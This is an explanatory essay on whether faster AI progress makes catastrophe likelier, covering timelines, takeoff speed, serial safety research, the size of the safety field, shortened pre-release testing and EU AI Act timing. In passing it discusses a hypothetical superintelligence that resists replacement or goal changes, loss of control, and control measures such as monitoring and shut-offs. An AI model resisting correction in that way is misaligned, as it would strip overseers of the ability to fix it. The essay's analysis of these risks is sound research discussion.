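# How the expected speed of AI progress bears on how safe the world is likely to be

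## What is the claim that faster AI progress makes the world less safe?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced quickly in the 2020s, and researchers disagree about how much further it will go and how soon. Some expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches skilled people at nearly all mental work, within a few years, followed by superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at the same work. Many of them see a serious chance of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. Their main technical worry is alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, because no one yet has a reliable way to do this for systems more capable than their human overseers.

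The people most impressed by the pace of AI are often the most worried about it. Mint's *AI labs’ all-or-nothing race leaves no time to fuss about safety* observes that inventors rarely panic over their own inventions, and that it is stranger still when those who do press ahead anyway. In the alarm of November 2026, too, the gloomiest warnings that Mother Jones collected came from people who expected very fast progress. Optimism about speed here means only expecting AI to advance fast, and a person can expect that with dread because fast progress leaves less time to prepare.

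### Four meanings of speed

The newsletter writer Zvi points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that "How fast is AI going?" can mean four different questions, and that forecasters talk past each other when they don't specify which one they are answering.

The *arrival date* is the time when AI of some stated ability first exists. A person's "timelines" are their estimate of that date, called short if they expect it soon and long if they expect it late. The stated ability matters a great deal. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation non-profit METR, argues in *Not all short timelines are created equal* that people who forecast AGI within a year or two are especially likely to mean a milder version of it.

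The *rate of progress* is how fast AI abilities are improving now, by a stated measure. In November 2026, METR found that progress at the AI company Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years on well-specified tests, Mother Jones reported, while Anthropic's rival OpenAI, using a similar measure, found only a small increase for its own models. A fast rate doesn't guarantee that advanced AI will arrive early, because there may be a lot of progress still to make.

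*Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) sharply distinguished it from the date when human-level AI arrives. One can expect a long wait followed by a fast takeoff, or a short wait followed by a slow one. Bostrom defined takeoff as beginning when the best system matches an ordinary adult's intellect and ending when it vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. In his terms, a fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

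Researchers have since used "slow takeoff" in different ways, so the term is unclear unless it is defined. Cotra describes as "slow" a takeoff that leads from automated science to an unrecognisable world within a few years, which would be moderate on the 2014 scale. Other researchers measure takeoff from a point before AI reaches human level. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* uses the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them.

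*Diffusion* is the spread of an AI ability from the laboratory into firms, governments and daily life. It can lag far behind invention. According to a podcast summary by Tom Reed, society could spend years learning to use today's models even if companies stopped training new ones. The essay *My AI Opinions* (2026) suggests that the lag could be shorter for AGI because it could install itself, so a firm would not have to hire an IT department and specialists. Regulation could still delay its spread for years.

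Cotra gives an example in which someone could expect fast progress in one of these senses but not another. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, robotics and spacecraft. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. On the fast-takeoff view, AI systems improve their successors until, within months, they are unimaginably superhuman, and centuries' worth of technology follows in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the same feedback operates only once machines have also taken over the physical side of making AI, so the change takes years. She suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophe expect neither. They accept that AGI may come very soon but think it will make research modestly faster, or just keep it from stagnating. Such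 a person may expect AGI sooner than many pessimists do and still be much calmer, so a survey of expected arrival dates alone would not show their disagreement about what happens afterwards.

The four also affect one another, though researchers disagree about the direction. Cotra thinks a slower takeoff probably goes with a later arrival. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues instead that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes early, partly because only a handful of leading laboratories would have to coordinate now. If that is right, delaying AGI could lead to a faster takeoff, and anyone claiming that "slower is safer" would need to specify what they mean by "slower".

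### The argument in steps

With the senses apart, the argument itself is short.

1. For powerful AI to be safe, people must finish certain work before it arrives: methods of alignment and control, laws and institutions, and security against theft and misuse.
2. That work takes time.
3. Faster AI progress shortens the time available.
4. The work does not speed up to match.
5. So faster progress leaves more of the work undone when powerful AI arrives, and the risk is higher.

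The argument that the work must come before superintelligence arrives assumes that a failure could not be reversed. Bostrom held that a hostile superintelligence would stop anyone from replacing it or changing its goals, so humanity would probably get one attempt. A critic can reply that some of the work is impossible until researchers can study systems nearly that powerful, in which case years gained early may be worth less than months gained late. This reply also complicates the third premise, because a later arrival date and a slower takeoff add time at different points. *Does it matter when the extra time comes?* evaluates both points.

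The claim that the work takes time is most plausible for institutions. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that fast change would force decisions far faster than human institutions are designed to make them, with no room for long deliberation or slow trial and error. But governments and companies might not use more time if they had it, a possibility discussed in *Do slower timelines give more room for preparation?*

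The argument depends most on its fourth premise. To illustrate this, Bostrom imagines a "universal accelerator" that speeds up everything. Events would happen in the same order, with the same preparations in place, only sooner. Suppose that, at the present pace, powerful AI is twenty years away and the necessary safety work will take fifteen, leaving five years to spare. If only AI progress doubles in speed, AI arrives in ten years with a third of the safety work undone. If both double, the safety work takes seven and a half years and still finishes before AI arrives. The outcome therefore depends on the ratio between the two speeds, which the claim that "AI is moving faster" leaves open. Whether safety work can keep up depends largely on how much of it is serial (each step has to wait for the one before) and how much is parallel (many people or machines can work on it at once). The section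 *How does less time for safety research turn into more risk?* examines this.

The final step, from unfinished work to higher risk, assumes that nothing else changes. But while the world waits for more advanced AI, it stays exposed to wars, pandemics and other dangerous technologies, and whatever causes the slowdown may also do harm. *Can slower progress make the world less safe?* discusses these cases.

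### Two corollaries, one about beliefs and one about the world

Two further claims follow from the argument, and people often confuse them. The claim about beliefs is that anyone who overestimates the pace of AI will tend to overestimate the danger too. The claim about the world is that slower progress gives people more time to prepare.

The claim about beliefs follows from the way a risk estimate breaks down. Call the probability of catastrophe, given that powerful AI arrives at a stated time, the *conditional risk* for that time. A person's overall estimate is then an average of conditional risks, weighted by how likely they think each arrival time *t* is:

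P(catastrophe) = Σ P(arrival at *t*) × P(catastrophe | arrival at *t*)

If less preparation means more danger, powerful AI is riskier if it arrives early, so anyone who overestimates the chance of early arrival will also overestimate the overall risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster puts the risk at 30% if powerful AI arrives this decade and 10% if it arrives later. If they see a 70% chance that it arrives this decade, their overall estimate is 24%. If they lower that chance to 30%, the estimate falls by a third, to 16%, even though they have not changed their mind about the risk in either case.

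If powerful AI arrives later and safety work continues in the meantime, more of that work will be complete by the time the AI arrives. This doesn't depend on anyone forecasting the arrival date.

Either claim can be true without the other. If alignment is so hard, or so easy, that two more decades would make no difference, slower progress would make no one safer. But a forecaster who wrongly believed that time helps, and who also overestimated the pace of progress, would have a higher estimate of the risk because of the mistake about pace, and would lower it on learning the true pace. If time does help, slower progress would make the world safer, but a forecaster who already had the pace right would have nothing to correct. Neither would one whose pessimism rests on something other than speed, such as a conviction that no company will ever put safety ahead of profit.

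Learning that AI will arrive in 2055 rather than 2035 corrects a forecast but doesn't give the world more time. A treaty that delays AI from 2035 to 2055 does, though it may also have side effects. So for people who believe more time helps, evidence that forecasters have exaggerated the pace of progress supports a lower estimate of risk, but it doesn't settle whether to slow AI down.

Neither claim requires that later is always better. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a tentative research note from Forethought in January 2026, estimated that the value of the future is 30–50% greater on medium timelines than on short ones, and 55–90% greater on medium timelines than on long ones. Those estimates imply that some delay helps but too much is harmful. Forethought calls the note rough, so the advantage of medium timelines is a possibility rather than an established finding.

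### Where the argument comes from

An early version of the argument concerned economic growth. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) asked on the forum LessWrong whether worlds growing at 1% a year would be more likely than worlds growing at 4% to build "friendly" AI, meaning AI with reliably good goals, before someone built the unfriendly kind. He still thought that treating growth as a large part of human welfare was an excellent first approximation for a future of steady technological progress, but he worried that growth would speed up unfriendly AI more than friendly AI. A richer world would hire more people to work on both, but extra people help most when the work divides easily. He thought friendly AI needed mathematical insights that build on one another, while developers could assemble unfriendly AI from many separate pieces and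 would gain more from brute computing power. He preferred worlds in which unfriendly AI would arrive by default in 2055 to worlds in which it would arrive in 2035.

He anticipated the objection that growth also funds safety research and produces more gifted people to do it. He answered that growth does the same for the rest of the AI field, which can make better use of the money and people. He wanted to know whether a conscientious person should pass up chances to speed up economic growth. He was not proposing that anyone try to slow the world economy, which he thought would achieve very little and could be risky.

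Some commenters were not persuaded. One thought the argument needed so many assumptions that the chance of all of them holding was below 1%, and that growth would have only a small effect even if they did. The reply was that any event, even a moon landing, looks improbable if you split one route to it into enough steps and ignore the other routes. Another commenter pointed out that mathematics already has institutions, such as peer review, that let many people share naturally serial work. A third feared that a stagnant society would become bitter and cut-throat, which would make it a bad place to build dangerous technology.

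The point about shared work is the most damaging to the original version, because growth speeds up both AI and safety research, and the effect on safety then depends on the difference between them. It is much less damaging to the case for slowing AI *alone*, because safety researchers would then keep their present pace and gain the extra years, whether or not their work was serial.

A year later Bostrom made the argument more general. He saw strong reasons to think that building superintelligence would become less dangerous over several decades. Research on controlling such systems was very young, with many of its best ideas less than ten years old. Helpful long-run trends, such as growing international cooperation, would also have more time to continue. He was answering the argument that superintelligence should perhaps come as soon as possible, because a well-made one could protect humanity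 from asteroids, pandemics and other new technologies. That argument, he said, assumes that building superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it happens.

He then divided existential risks into two kinds. A *state risk*, such as an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as the world stays in some condition. Faster progress reduces state risks by shortening the time the world is exposed to them. A *step risk* comes from a particular transition, and hurrying does little to reduce it, just as running across a minefield at double speed does not halve the danger. The arrival of superintelligence, at least with a fast takeoff, seemed to him to be a step risk, so the speed of progress would matter mainly by affecting how well people had prepared. Since he judged the state risks of 2014 to be low, a ten-year delay would add little state risk and might allow much more preparation.

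Bostrom thought that controlling a superintelligence takes foresight and theory more than accumulated experience. He therefore cared how much intellectual progress people have made by the time it arrives, and how able they are to apply it, rather than about calendar time in itself. If smarter researchers sped up both AI and safety work, a shorter wait would not necessarily mean less progress on safety.

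His conclusion also depended on whose interests count. He reached it from what he called the impersonal perspective, which counts future people equally with those alive now. The 2014 book already favoured speed from the standpoint of existing people alone, because almost all of them will otherwise die within a century and a good superintelligence might save them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) analyses that standpoint in detail and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting for people now living. It does not revise the 2014 argument about how likely catastrophe is. Bostrom notes in the forum version that he had also planned to analyse the timing that minimises existential risk, but left it out to keep the paper from growing longer.

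## How does less time for safety research turn into more risk?

If powerful AI arrives early, hiring more safety researchers can make up for some of the lost years, but not all of them if some of the research has to happen in sequence. People who argue about whether speed is dangerous often disagree about how much of the research is sequential.

### Work that people can share and work that has to wait

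The philosopher Toby Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, illustrates serial work with a skyscraper, whose builders must put up the structure of one storey before starting the next. Alignment research includes both serial and parallel work. Nate Soares (2022), in *A note about differential technological development*, treats the study of how existing AI systems behave as mostly parallel, because many people can make observations at once. He treats theoretical work on what minds and goals are as mostly serial, and it may need concepts that nobody has yet. He compares it to general relativity, which he doubts anyone could have reached without a researcher spending several years alone rebuilding the ideas. He also thinks that technical fields tend to grow up around slightly wrong concepts, and that replacing them often takes a new generation, trained in the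 field but still young enough to see it differently. If alignment needs three rounds of that, five years will not be enough, however many people join.

Soares was answering colleagues who do research that speeds up AI and justify it by saying that it speeds up alignment even more. In his toy example, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Nine hundred of them divide into five-year pieces that 180 people could do in parallel. The other hundred make up four problems that each take 25 years from start to finish, so the whole job takes at least 25 years even if people work on all four at once. If AGI is 26 years away, research that completes all 900 of the parallel person-years but brings AGI forward by two years makes success impossible, because only 24 years remain for the 25-year problems.

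One commenter on LessWrong noticed that all of the note's examples of serial work come from mathematics or theory. Engineering is much easier to share out, the commenter wrote, as the rapid technical progress of wartime shows. The reply was that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle. Once somebody does, a great many engineers could help. The two sides therefore agree about engineering, and disagree about whether alignment is still waiting for its basic ideas. Another commenter doubted that it needs a full theory at all, and thought a rough "craft" of alignment might do for AI of about human ability, which could then help with the next stage. (Safety research done by AI comes up again in *Does it matter when the extra time comes?*)

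Some safety research must be done step by step at first, but can later be divided among many people. Interpretability, the attempt to understand what is going on inside an AI model, is an example. Someone has to find a good way to interpret a given type of model before hundreds of others can apply it.

It is very unclear how long the serial part might take. Ord accepts that novel, deep research may need a long pipeline, but he is less certain about this than about any other effect he discusses, and the business examples he knew of had timescales of a couple of years at most. Soares's toy example uses 25 years, which he calls optimistic. Neither figure comes from measuring alignment research, and the case for slowing AI depends heavily on which is closer to the truth.

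The boundary between serial and parallel work can also move. A LessWrong question, *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, asks for techniques that would let alignment theorists divide up problems that seem to need long, solitary thought. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the ability to divide, coordinate and recombine work as a technology. On this view, research advances only as fast as the scarcer input allows, whether that is researchers or the ability to use them in parallel. Without that ability, a sudden influx of people into alignment would leave many of them with little useful to do.

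Even when newcomers are useful, they may not speed up work already under way. If every gifted researcher starts a new project, a field four times as large has four times as many projects, but none of them finishes sooner. The extra projects still help, since one of them may be the right one, but only if there is time to complete it.

### A worked example

A simple model separates the two effects. Suppose that people now do *s* researcher-years of safety work a year, and that this effort grows continuously at a rate *g*. If powerful AI arrives *T* years from now, the research done by then is:

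S(T) = s(e^(gT) − 1)/g

S(T) is the total safety research effort between now and *T*. The outcome is safe if S(T) exceeds *W*, the amount of research that safety requires. Nobody knows *W*, so it has to be a range of possible values.

All the numbers below are invented. Let *s* be 1,000 researcher-years a year and *g* be 25%. Let *W* be log-uniform between 1,000 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, so that it is equally likely to fall between 1,000 and 10,000, between 10,000 and 100,000, or between 100,000 and 1,000,000. Each tenfold increase in completed research then adds 1/3 to the probability of success, which is log₁₀(S(T)/1,000)/3.

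If AI arrives in two years, researchers will have done about 2,600 researcher-years of work, and the chance of a safe outcome is about 14%. With five years, the figures rise to about 10,000 researcher-years and 33%, and with fifteen years, to about 166,000 and 74%. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | AI arrives in 2 years | In 5 years | In 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 14% | 33% | 74% |
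| The field starts twice as large | 24% | 43% | 84% |
| The field never grows | 10% | 23% | 39% |
| *W* is between 1,000 and 10,000 | 41% | nearly 100% | 100% |
| *W* is between 100,000 and 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| The work also needs six years in sequence | 0% | 0% | 74% |

Growth in the field matters little over two years, but without it the fifteen-year figure falls by almost half. In the original fifteen-year case, the field is largest in the last three years. If AI came after twelve years instead, researchers would therefore lose a fifth of the time but 54% of the research, and the chance of safety would drop from 74% to 63%.

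In this model, more researchers can make up for less time. Doubling the field adds ten percentage points at each of the three dates. But to do fifteen years' research in five, the field would have to start nearly seventeen times as large.

The range chosen for *W* matters even more. Someone who thinks safety is fairly easy (the fourth row) sees a large difference between two years and five, but almost none between five and fifteen. Someone who thinks it is very hard sees no difference between two and five, because neither gives any real chance of success. These two people could agree on when AI will arrive and still disagree about whether three more years are worth having. The results also depend heavily on the log-uniform distribution. If *W* is instead equally likely to be any number of researcher-years between 1,000 and 1,000,000, most of the probability lies in the hundreds of thousands,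 and the three chances fall to 0.2%, 0.9% and 17%.

The economist Charles Jones found the same pattern when he studied money instead of time. According to DT Next's *Future-proofing*, he concluded that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk was justified in almost every scenario he examined. The exceptions were scenarios where the risk of extinction was low, or where it was high but little could be done about it.

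The last row adds a serial floor by supposing that safety also needs four 18-month steps, each of which builds on the one before. Together they take six years, however many people work on them, so AI that arrives in two or five years arrives too early. The fifteen-year figure doesn't change, because fifteen years is long enough for all four steps. With the floor, a delay from five years to six raises the chance of safety from zero to 38%, rather than from 33% to 38%.

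That jump depends on treating the floor as certain and exact. If there is only an even chance that it exists, the five-year figure is about 17%. If the steps take 15 months each, researchers finish them in exactly five years and the figure returns to 33%. Soares's argument that lost time can be fatal therefore holds only if the serial work takes nearly as long as the time remaining, or longer.

The model also counts every researcher-year equally, which Ord gives reasons to doubt. He thinks people are "nearsighted" about distant dangers. Someone who works on a threat decades ahead may choose the wrong threat or the wrong approach, or do slowly by hand what later tools would make easy. In 2014 he thought it quite plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. But he also thought an early hour spent building up the field could produce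 a hundred extra hours of work afterwards. In the model's terms, early years may add little to S(T) directly but a lot through *g*, so losing them would reduce the field's growth more than its immediate results.

### How large the field is

The invented numbers are close to the real ones. In September 2025 about 1,100 people worked full-time at organisations concerned with AI safety, roughly 600 of them on technical research and 500 on governance, policy and advocacy. In 2022 the figures were 300 and 100, so the number of technical staff grew by about 26% a year. If only technical researchers count, the model should start at 600 instead of 1,000, which lowers each of its three original figures by about seven points.

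These estimates are rough and probably too low. They add up the staff of known organisations, which leaves out many Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety without calling it that. China may not add many independent researchers, since ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent safety work there has almost no funding.

Estimates of the number of safety staff at the large AI companies depend heavily on who is counted. The business-intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the firm found 373 people working full-time on safety out of more than 11,000 employees, about 3%. Glass.ai counted generously, including temporary fellows and people with vague job titles.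 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but none gave its own figure. Anthropic said that the estimate of 119 for its staff "materially understates" the number of people whose daily work is reducing risk. The tally of 1,100, by contrast, included only 40 technical staff at Anthropic.

Far more people build AI than study its safety, even if the 3% figure is several times too small. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University counted about 1.6 million job postings for AI developers in the United States between January 2010 and February 2026. This gives only a sense of scale, because the number of postings is not the number of people, and the definition includes people who deploy AI as well as those who train it.

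The gap in money is even wider. DT Next compares the trillions of dollars going into AI development with an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million in a year on reducing existential risk from AI. Stephen McAleese, a software engineer, made that estimate from grant databases, and it is already out of date. The *AI safety funder bulletin* records that one funder, Longview, directed more than $60 million in 2025, more than double its 2024 amount, and that the total on its website rose by another $177 million in the first half of 2026.

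Published safety research has been growing much faster than the rest of the published field, which suggests that safety work is catching up. At three of the main machine-learning conferences, safety papers made up 0.3% of those accepted in 2019, 1.5% in 2023 and 8.3% in 2026, according to a count in which a language model classified each paper by its title and abstract. But AI companies rarely publish the details of how they build their best models, so conference papers leave out much of the work that safety research has to keep up with. A larger share of papers also doesn't show that there is anywhere near enough safety research. In the model, that depends on how the total amount of safety work compares with *W*, which remains unknown.

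Many people want to join the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reported in December 2025 that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, had risen about twentyfold in three years, and that its admission rate was nearly as low as Harvard's. Applications grew far faster than staff. The field seems limited more by places, mentors and money than by the supply of willing recruits. If so, funders could raise *g*.

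Donors' ability to fund safety research depends on the AI industry itself. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, tied the next wave of philanthropic money to the stock-market listings of AI companies. Anthropic's listing has since gone ahead. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how badly safety funding would suffer if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value, and suspects that several of the main donors hold much of their wealth in AI. One commenter thought a loss of funding might be fine in that case, because safety money would matter less if AI had stalled.

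A slowdown in AI progress that leaves safety funding intact is worth much more than one caused by a crash. In the worked example, with 25% growth in the safety field, moving the arrival of AI from five years away to ten would raise the chance of safety from 33% to 55%. If whatever slowed AI also stopped the field from growing, ten years would yield 10,000 researcher-years, almost exactly what five years would yield with growth, and the chance would stay at 33%.

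### Shorter tests before release

Nobody can yet observe how a shorter wait for superintelligence affects safety, but the time companies spend testing each new model is easier to observe. At OpenAI, it seems to have shrunk a great deal. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Tom Chivers, 2025) relays an April 2025 Financial Times report that the company, which had once allowed months for safety testing, now gave only days. GPT-4's testers had six months before its release in 2023. Testers of newer models sometimes had less than a week, and one current tester objected that this was a time for more caution, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which draws on the same report.

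Shorter testing can leave dangers undiscovered. Testers found some of GPT-4's worrying abilities only after two months with the model, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing raises safety concerns* (2025). If they had tested it for only a week, OpenAI would have released the model without knowing about those abilities. Testing, like the rest of safety research, includes some work that people can do at the same time and some that has to be done in order. A larger team might have found the abilities sooner if the difficulty was the number of things to try. It would have helped less if testers needed those weeks to learn how the model behaved and to follow one finding to the next.

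Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". A spokesperson also defended its safety practices as rigorous. Better tools and earlier experience could well let testers do in two weeks what once took two months, so a shorter test isn't always worse. But that would not explain why some of the testers thought they had too little time. All of these accounts come from a single newspaper report and mostly unnamed sources, and they concern one company.

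OpenAI's arrangements have since changed. In November 2026, Zvi's *AI #195* mentioned its new "somewhat embedded evaluators", outsiders who assess its models from a position partly inside the company. If they can examine a model during training, they may regain some of the time lost to a short final test. But having these evaluators doesn't by itself show how long anyone now gets to test a finished model before release.

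### The objection that timelines hardly matter

The alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) argued in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* that researchers can mostly ignore AGI's arrival date when choosing what to work on. He estimated that turning the best current alignment idea into a working, tested system would take about 18 months, and probably less than six months. If AGI is further off than that, researchers should look for better ideas and deeper understanding, whether it is ten years away or a hundred. For recruitment and training, the threshold is about five years, since a talented beginner may need three to five years of study before contributing much.

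Wentworth's claim is about decisions, and it is compatible with everything in the worked example. He says in the same post that the difference between ten, thirty and a hundred years may matter a lot for humanity's chances of survival. A hiker who must cross a desert before the water runs out should walk in the same direction with two days' supply or ten, but is much likelier to survive with ten. Readers could easily mistake the claim for a denial that time matters, and Zach Stein-Perlman predicted in a reply that they would.

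Daniel Paleka and Adam Jermyn also disputed the narrow claim. Paleka argued that AGI built within ten years will probably resemble current models, whereas AGI built in thirty years may be quite different, and methods for reading the insides of today's models might then fail completely. Wentworth agreed that the type of AI matters but thought researchers should ask about it directly rather than infer it from dates. Jermyn replied that dates can be informative in their own right. For example, if the world lost the ability to make computer chips, AGI would come later, and developers would have time to find designs that need less computing power.

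Another commenter thought that the choice of project should depend on the time available, because some projects, such as working out what makes a system an agent, become useful only after many years, while others, such as better ways of confining an AI, might gain a few weeks at short notice. Wentworth called this a crux. He expects the important progress to come from solving problems that block many approaches at once, so that each solution helps straight away. If he is right, alignment has few long projects that are useless until complete, and a researcher loses little by starting a project too late to finish it. If Soares is right, alignment has several such projects. Their disagreement about serial work therefore affects whether a researcher should care about timelines.

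Wentworth's rule has an exception that has become more important since 2022. He told a commenter that timelines do matter if there is a non-trivial chance of takeoff within about 18 months, but that most forecasters at the time were very confident there was not. In November 2026 Zvi wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, though they also might not. By Wentworth's test, anyone who shares that view should be thinking about which existing ideas to put into practice now.

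Uncertainty about when AI will arrive is a further reason for researchers to consider timing. In an addendum to his 2014 essay, Ord credits Owen Cotton-Barratt with the point that if the danger comes early, few people will have worked on it, so each person's work matters more. In the worked example, an extra researcher-year done today raises the chance of safety 64 times as much if AI arrives in two years as it does if AI arrives in fifteen. Even someone who thinks an early arrival unlikely might therefore spend much of their effort preparing for it. The advice reverses if alignment needs at least six years of successive steps. Work aimed at a two-year deadline would then be wasted, and researchers should start on the long sequence and hope they have time to finish it. In his later essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world and that this uncertainty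 should shape the mix of work that people do collectively. Some researchers could prepare for an early arrival while others begin work that will be useful only if AI arrives late.

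## Do slower timelines give more room for preparation?

Passing laws, writing technical standards, training inspectors and building public understanding also take years, and much of this work has to be done in order. Auditors need a written standard to check a company against, and a standards body can't write one until legislators have decided what to require. Slower AI progress should therefore help institutions at least as much as it helps researchers, provided the institutions use the extra years.

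### How long a law takes

The European Union's AI Act was the first law to regulate AI across the economy. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties apply in stages, and in July 2026 a second law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed some of them. The dates below come from The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, and the last column shows the time since the proposal.

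| Duties | Original start | Start after the Omnibus | Time from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged | 3 years 9 months |
| Duties on makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged | 4 years 3 months |
| Telling people when they are dealing with an AI or a deepfake | August 2026 | Unchanged | 5 years 3 months |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
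| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

Forecasts of powerful AI run from 2027 to 2050 and beyond. Neither set of high-risk duties will apply yet if powerful AI arrives in mid-2027, but both will have applied for more than three years if it arrives at the start of 2032.

Laws that nobody has proposed yet are a harder case. A bill introduced in January 2027 would take effect in October 2030 if it moved at the pace of the first bans, but not until August 2033 at the pace of the hiring and credit rules. If advanced AI arrives in 2032, there is time for the quick law but not the slow one. Legislators could go through even the slow process three times by 2050, correcting their mistakes each time.

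One law is a small sample, and the AI Act is unusually broad. The Omnibus, which mainly gives companies more time, took only eight months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to its entry into force. European institutions can therefore move fast, at least for laws of this kind.

The postponed duties, which cover recruitment software, credit scoring, toys and lifts, also matter less for preventing catastrophe than the duties on makers of general-purpose models. The duties on those companies started on time, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. So the postponement is better evidence of how long institutions take to act than of how exposed Europe is to superintelligence.

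The delays came in the work that had to follow the vote. According to The Legal 500, the recitals of the Omnibus cite late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for the postponement. In October 2026, member states were still establishing their supervisory authorities and the Commission was still issuing guidelines, according to the data-privacy consultant Andres Ojaver in Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026). Officials also had to fit the Act together with existing laws on data protection and cybersecurity.

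### Slow adoption as a source of time

Some people think the world already has decades to prepare, because an invention changes little until people put it to use. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they are predicting slow effects rather than small ones.

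"AI as Normal Technology" separates four stages, each with its own speed limit: inventing a new AI method, building products with it, getting people to adopt the products, and changing organisations, habits and laws to suit them. Electric power took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners gained little from it until they had redesigned their factories around production lines.

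Caution slows adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected cases that doctors had already spotted.

Having access to AI also doesn't mean using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor add in a later newsletter, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), that almost a year after ChatGPT gained its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. Use may have increased since then.

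If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the argument that speed is dangerous fails at its third premise, that faster AI progress shortens the time available. They hold that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it, so the pace of development matters much less. When many readers warmed to their essay after the disappointing launch of GPT-5, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that a weak model didn't support their view any more than a breakthrough the next day would undermine it. On their account, learning that AI abilities have been improving more slowly than expected is little reason to lower an estimate of the danger.

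Slow adoption gives more time to prepare only for dangers that depend on adoption, such as job losses and most accidents in hospitals and banks. Replying to the journalist Derek Thompson in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. For misuse, they rely instead on "resilience", society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Slow adoption could even make misuse worse. They list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended against AI-assisted cyberattacks, and these are unlikely to be the quickest to adopt AI-assisted defences.

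Loss of control could also happen before a model is widely adopted, because a company can use it internally on the day it finishes training. For this danger, Narayanan and Kapoor argue instead that people can control capable AI without solving alignment, using familiar engineering methods such as monitoring, restricted access and automatic shut-offs. They also think self-improvement would not remove the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. But in a footnote to the 2025 guide, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does begin to improve itself. They note that a reader can accept their claims about the economy without accepting their claims about safety, because the arguments barely overlap. That seems the right way to read them. Slow adoption gives workers and regulators time to adjust, but it is weak evidence that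 the world has decades to prepare for the dangers that worry pessimists most.

### An early case for optimism

*Why I’m Optimistic About Near-Term AI Risk*, a 2022 LessWrong post, extended the argument to existential risk. It predicted that companies would keep building on general models until they ran short of training data, but would start turning to smaller, cheaper versions specialised for particular tasks before then. Adoption would be held back because industries would be slow to change their practices. The post accepted that such tools might eventually become dangerous, but did not foresee this path leading to high existential risk within a decade or so.

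One commenter replied that several laboratories were openly pursuing AGI whether or not narrower products made money. Another pointed out that a single incautious laboratory could create the danger, so the forecast would hold only if every laboratory behaved well for ten years or more. Part of the forecast now looks wrong. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that by October 2025 all the major general-purpose models were trained to reason through problems, and AI systems were getting better at planning, using tools and working on their own. This progress had come largely without bigger training runs, so a shortage of data would not necessarily have stopped it.

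The comments below the post also show that much of the optimism came from expecting a longer wait for transformative AI. One commenter broadly agreed with the post's picture of the next ten years, but still put the risk of existential catastrophe at about 20% if transformative AI arrived within that time. Another said 25%. Both figures were higher than the same person's overall estimate, as the formula for conditional risk predicts.

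The post also recommended that, rather than relax, most of the field use the time to train people, build organisations and start projects that would take 10 to 20 years. If danger were close, researchers would have to drop much of this and gamble on whatever might work quickly.

### Hanson's case for waiting

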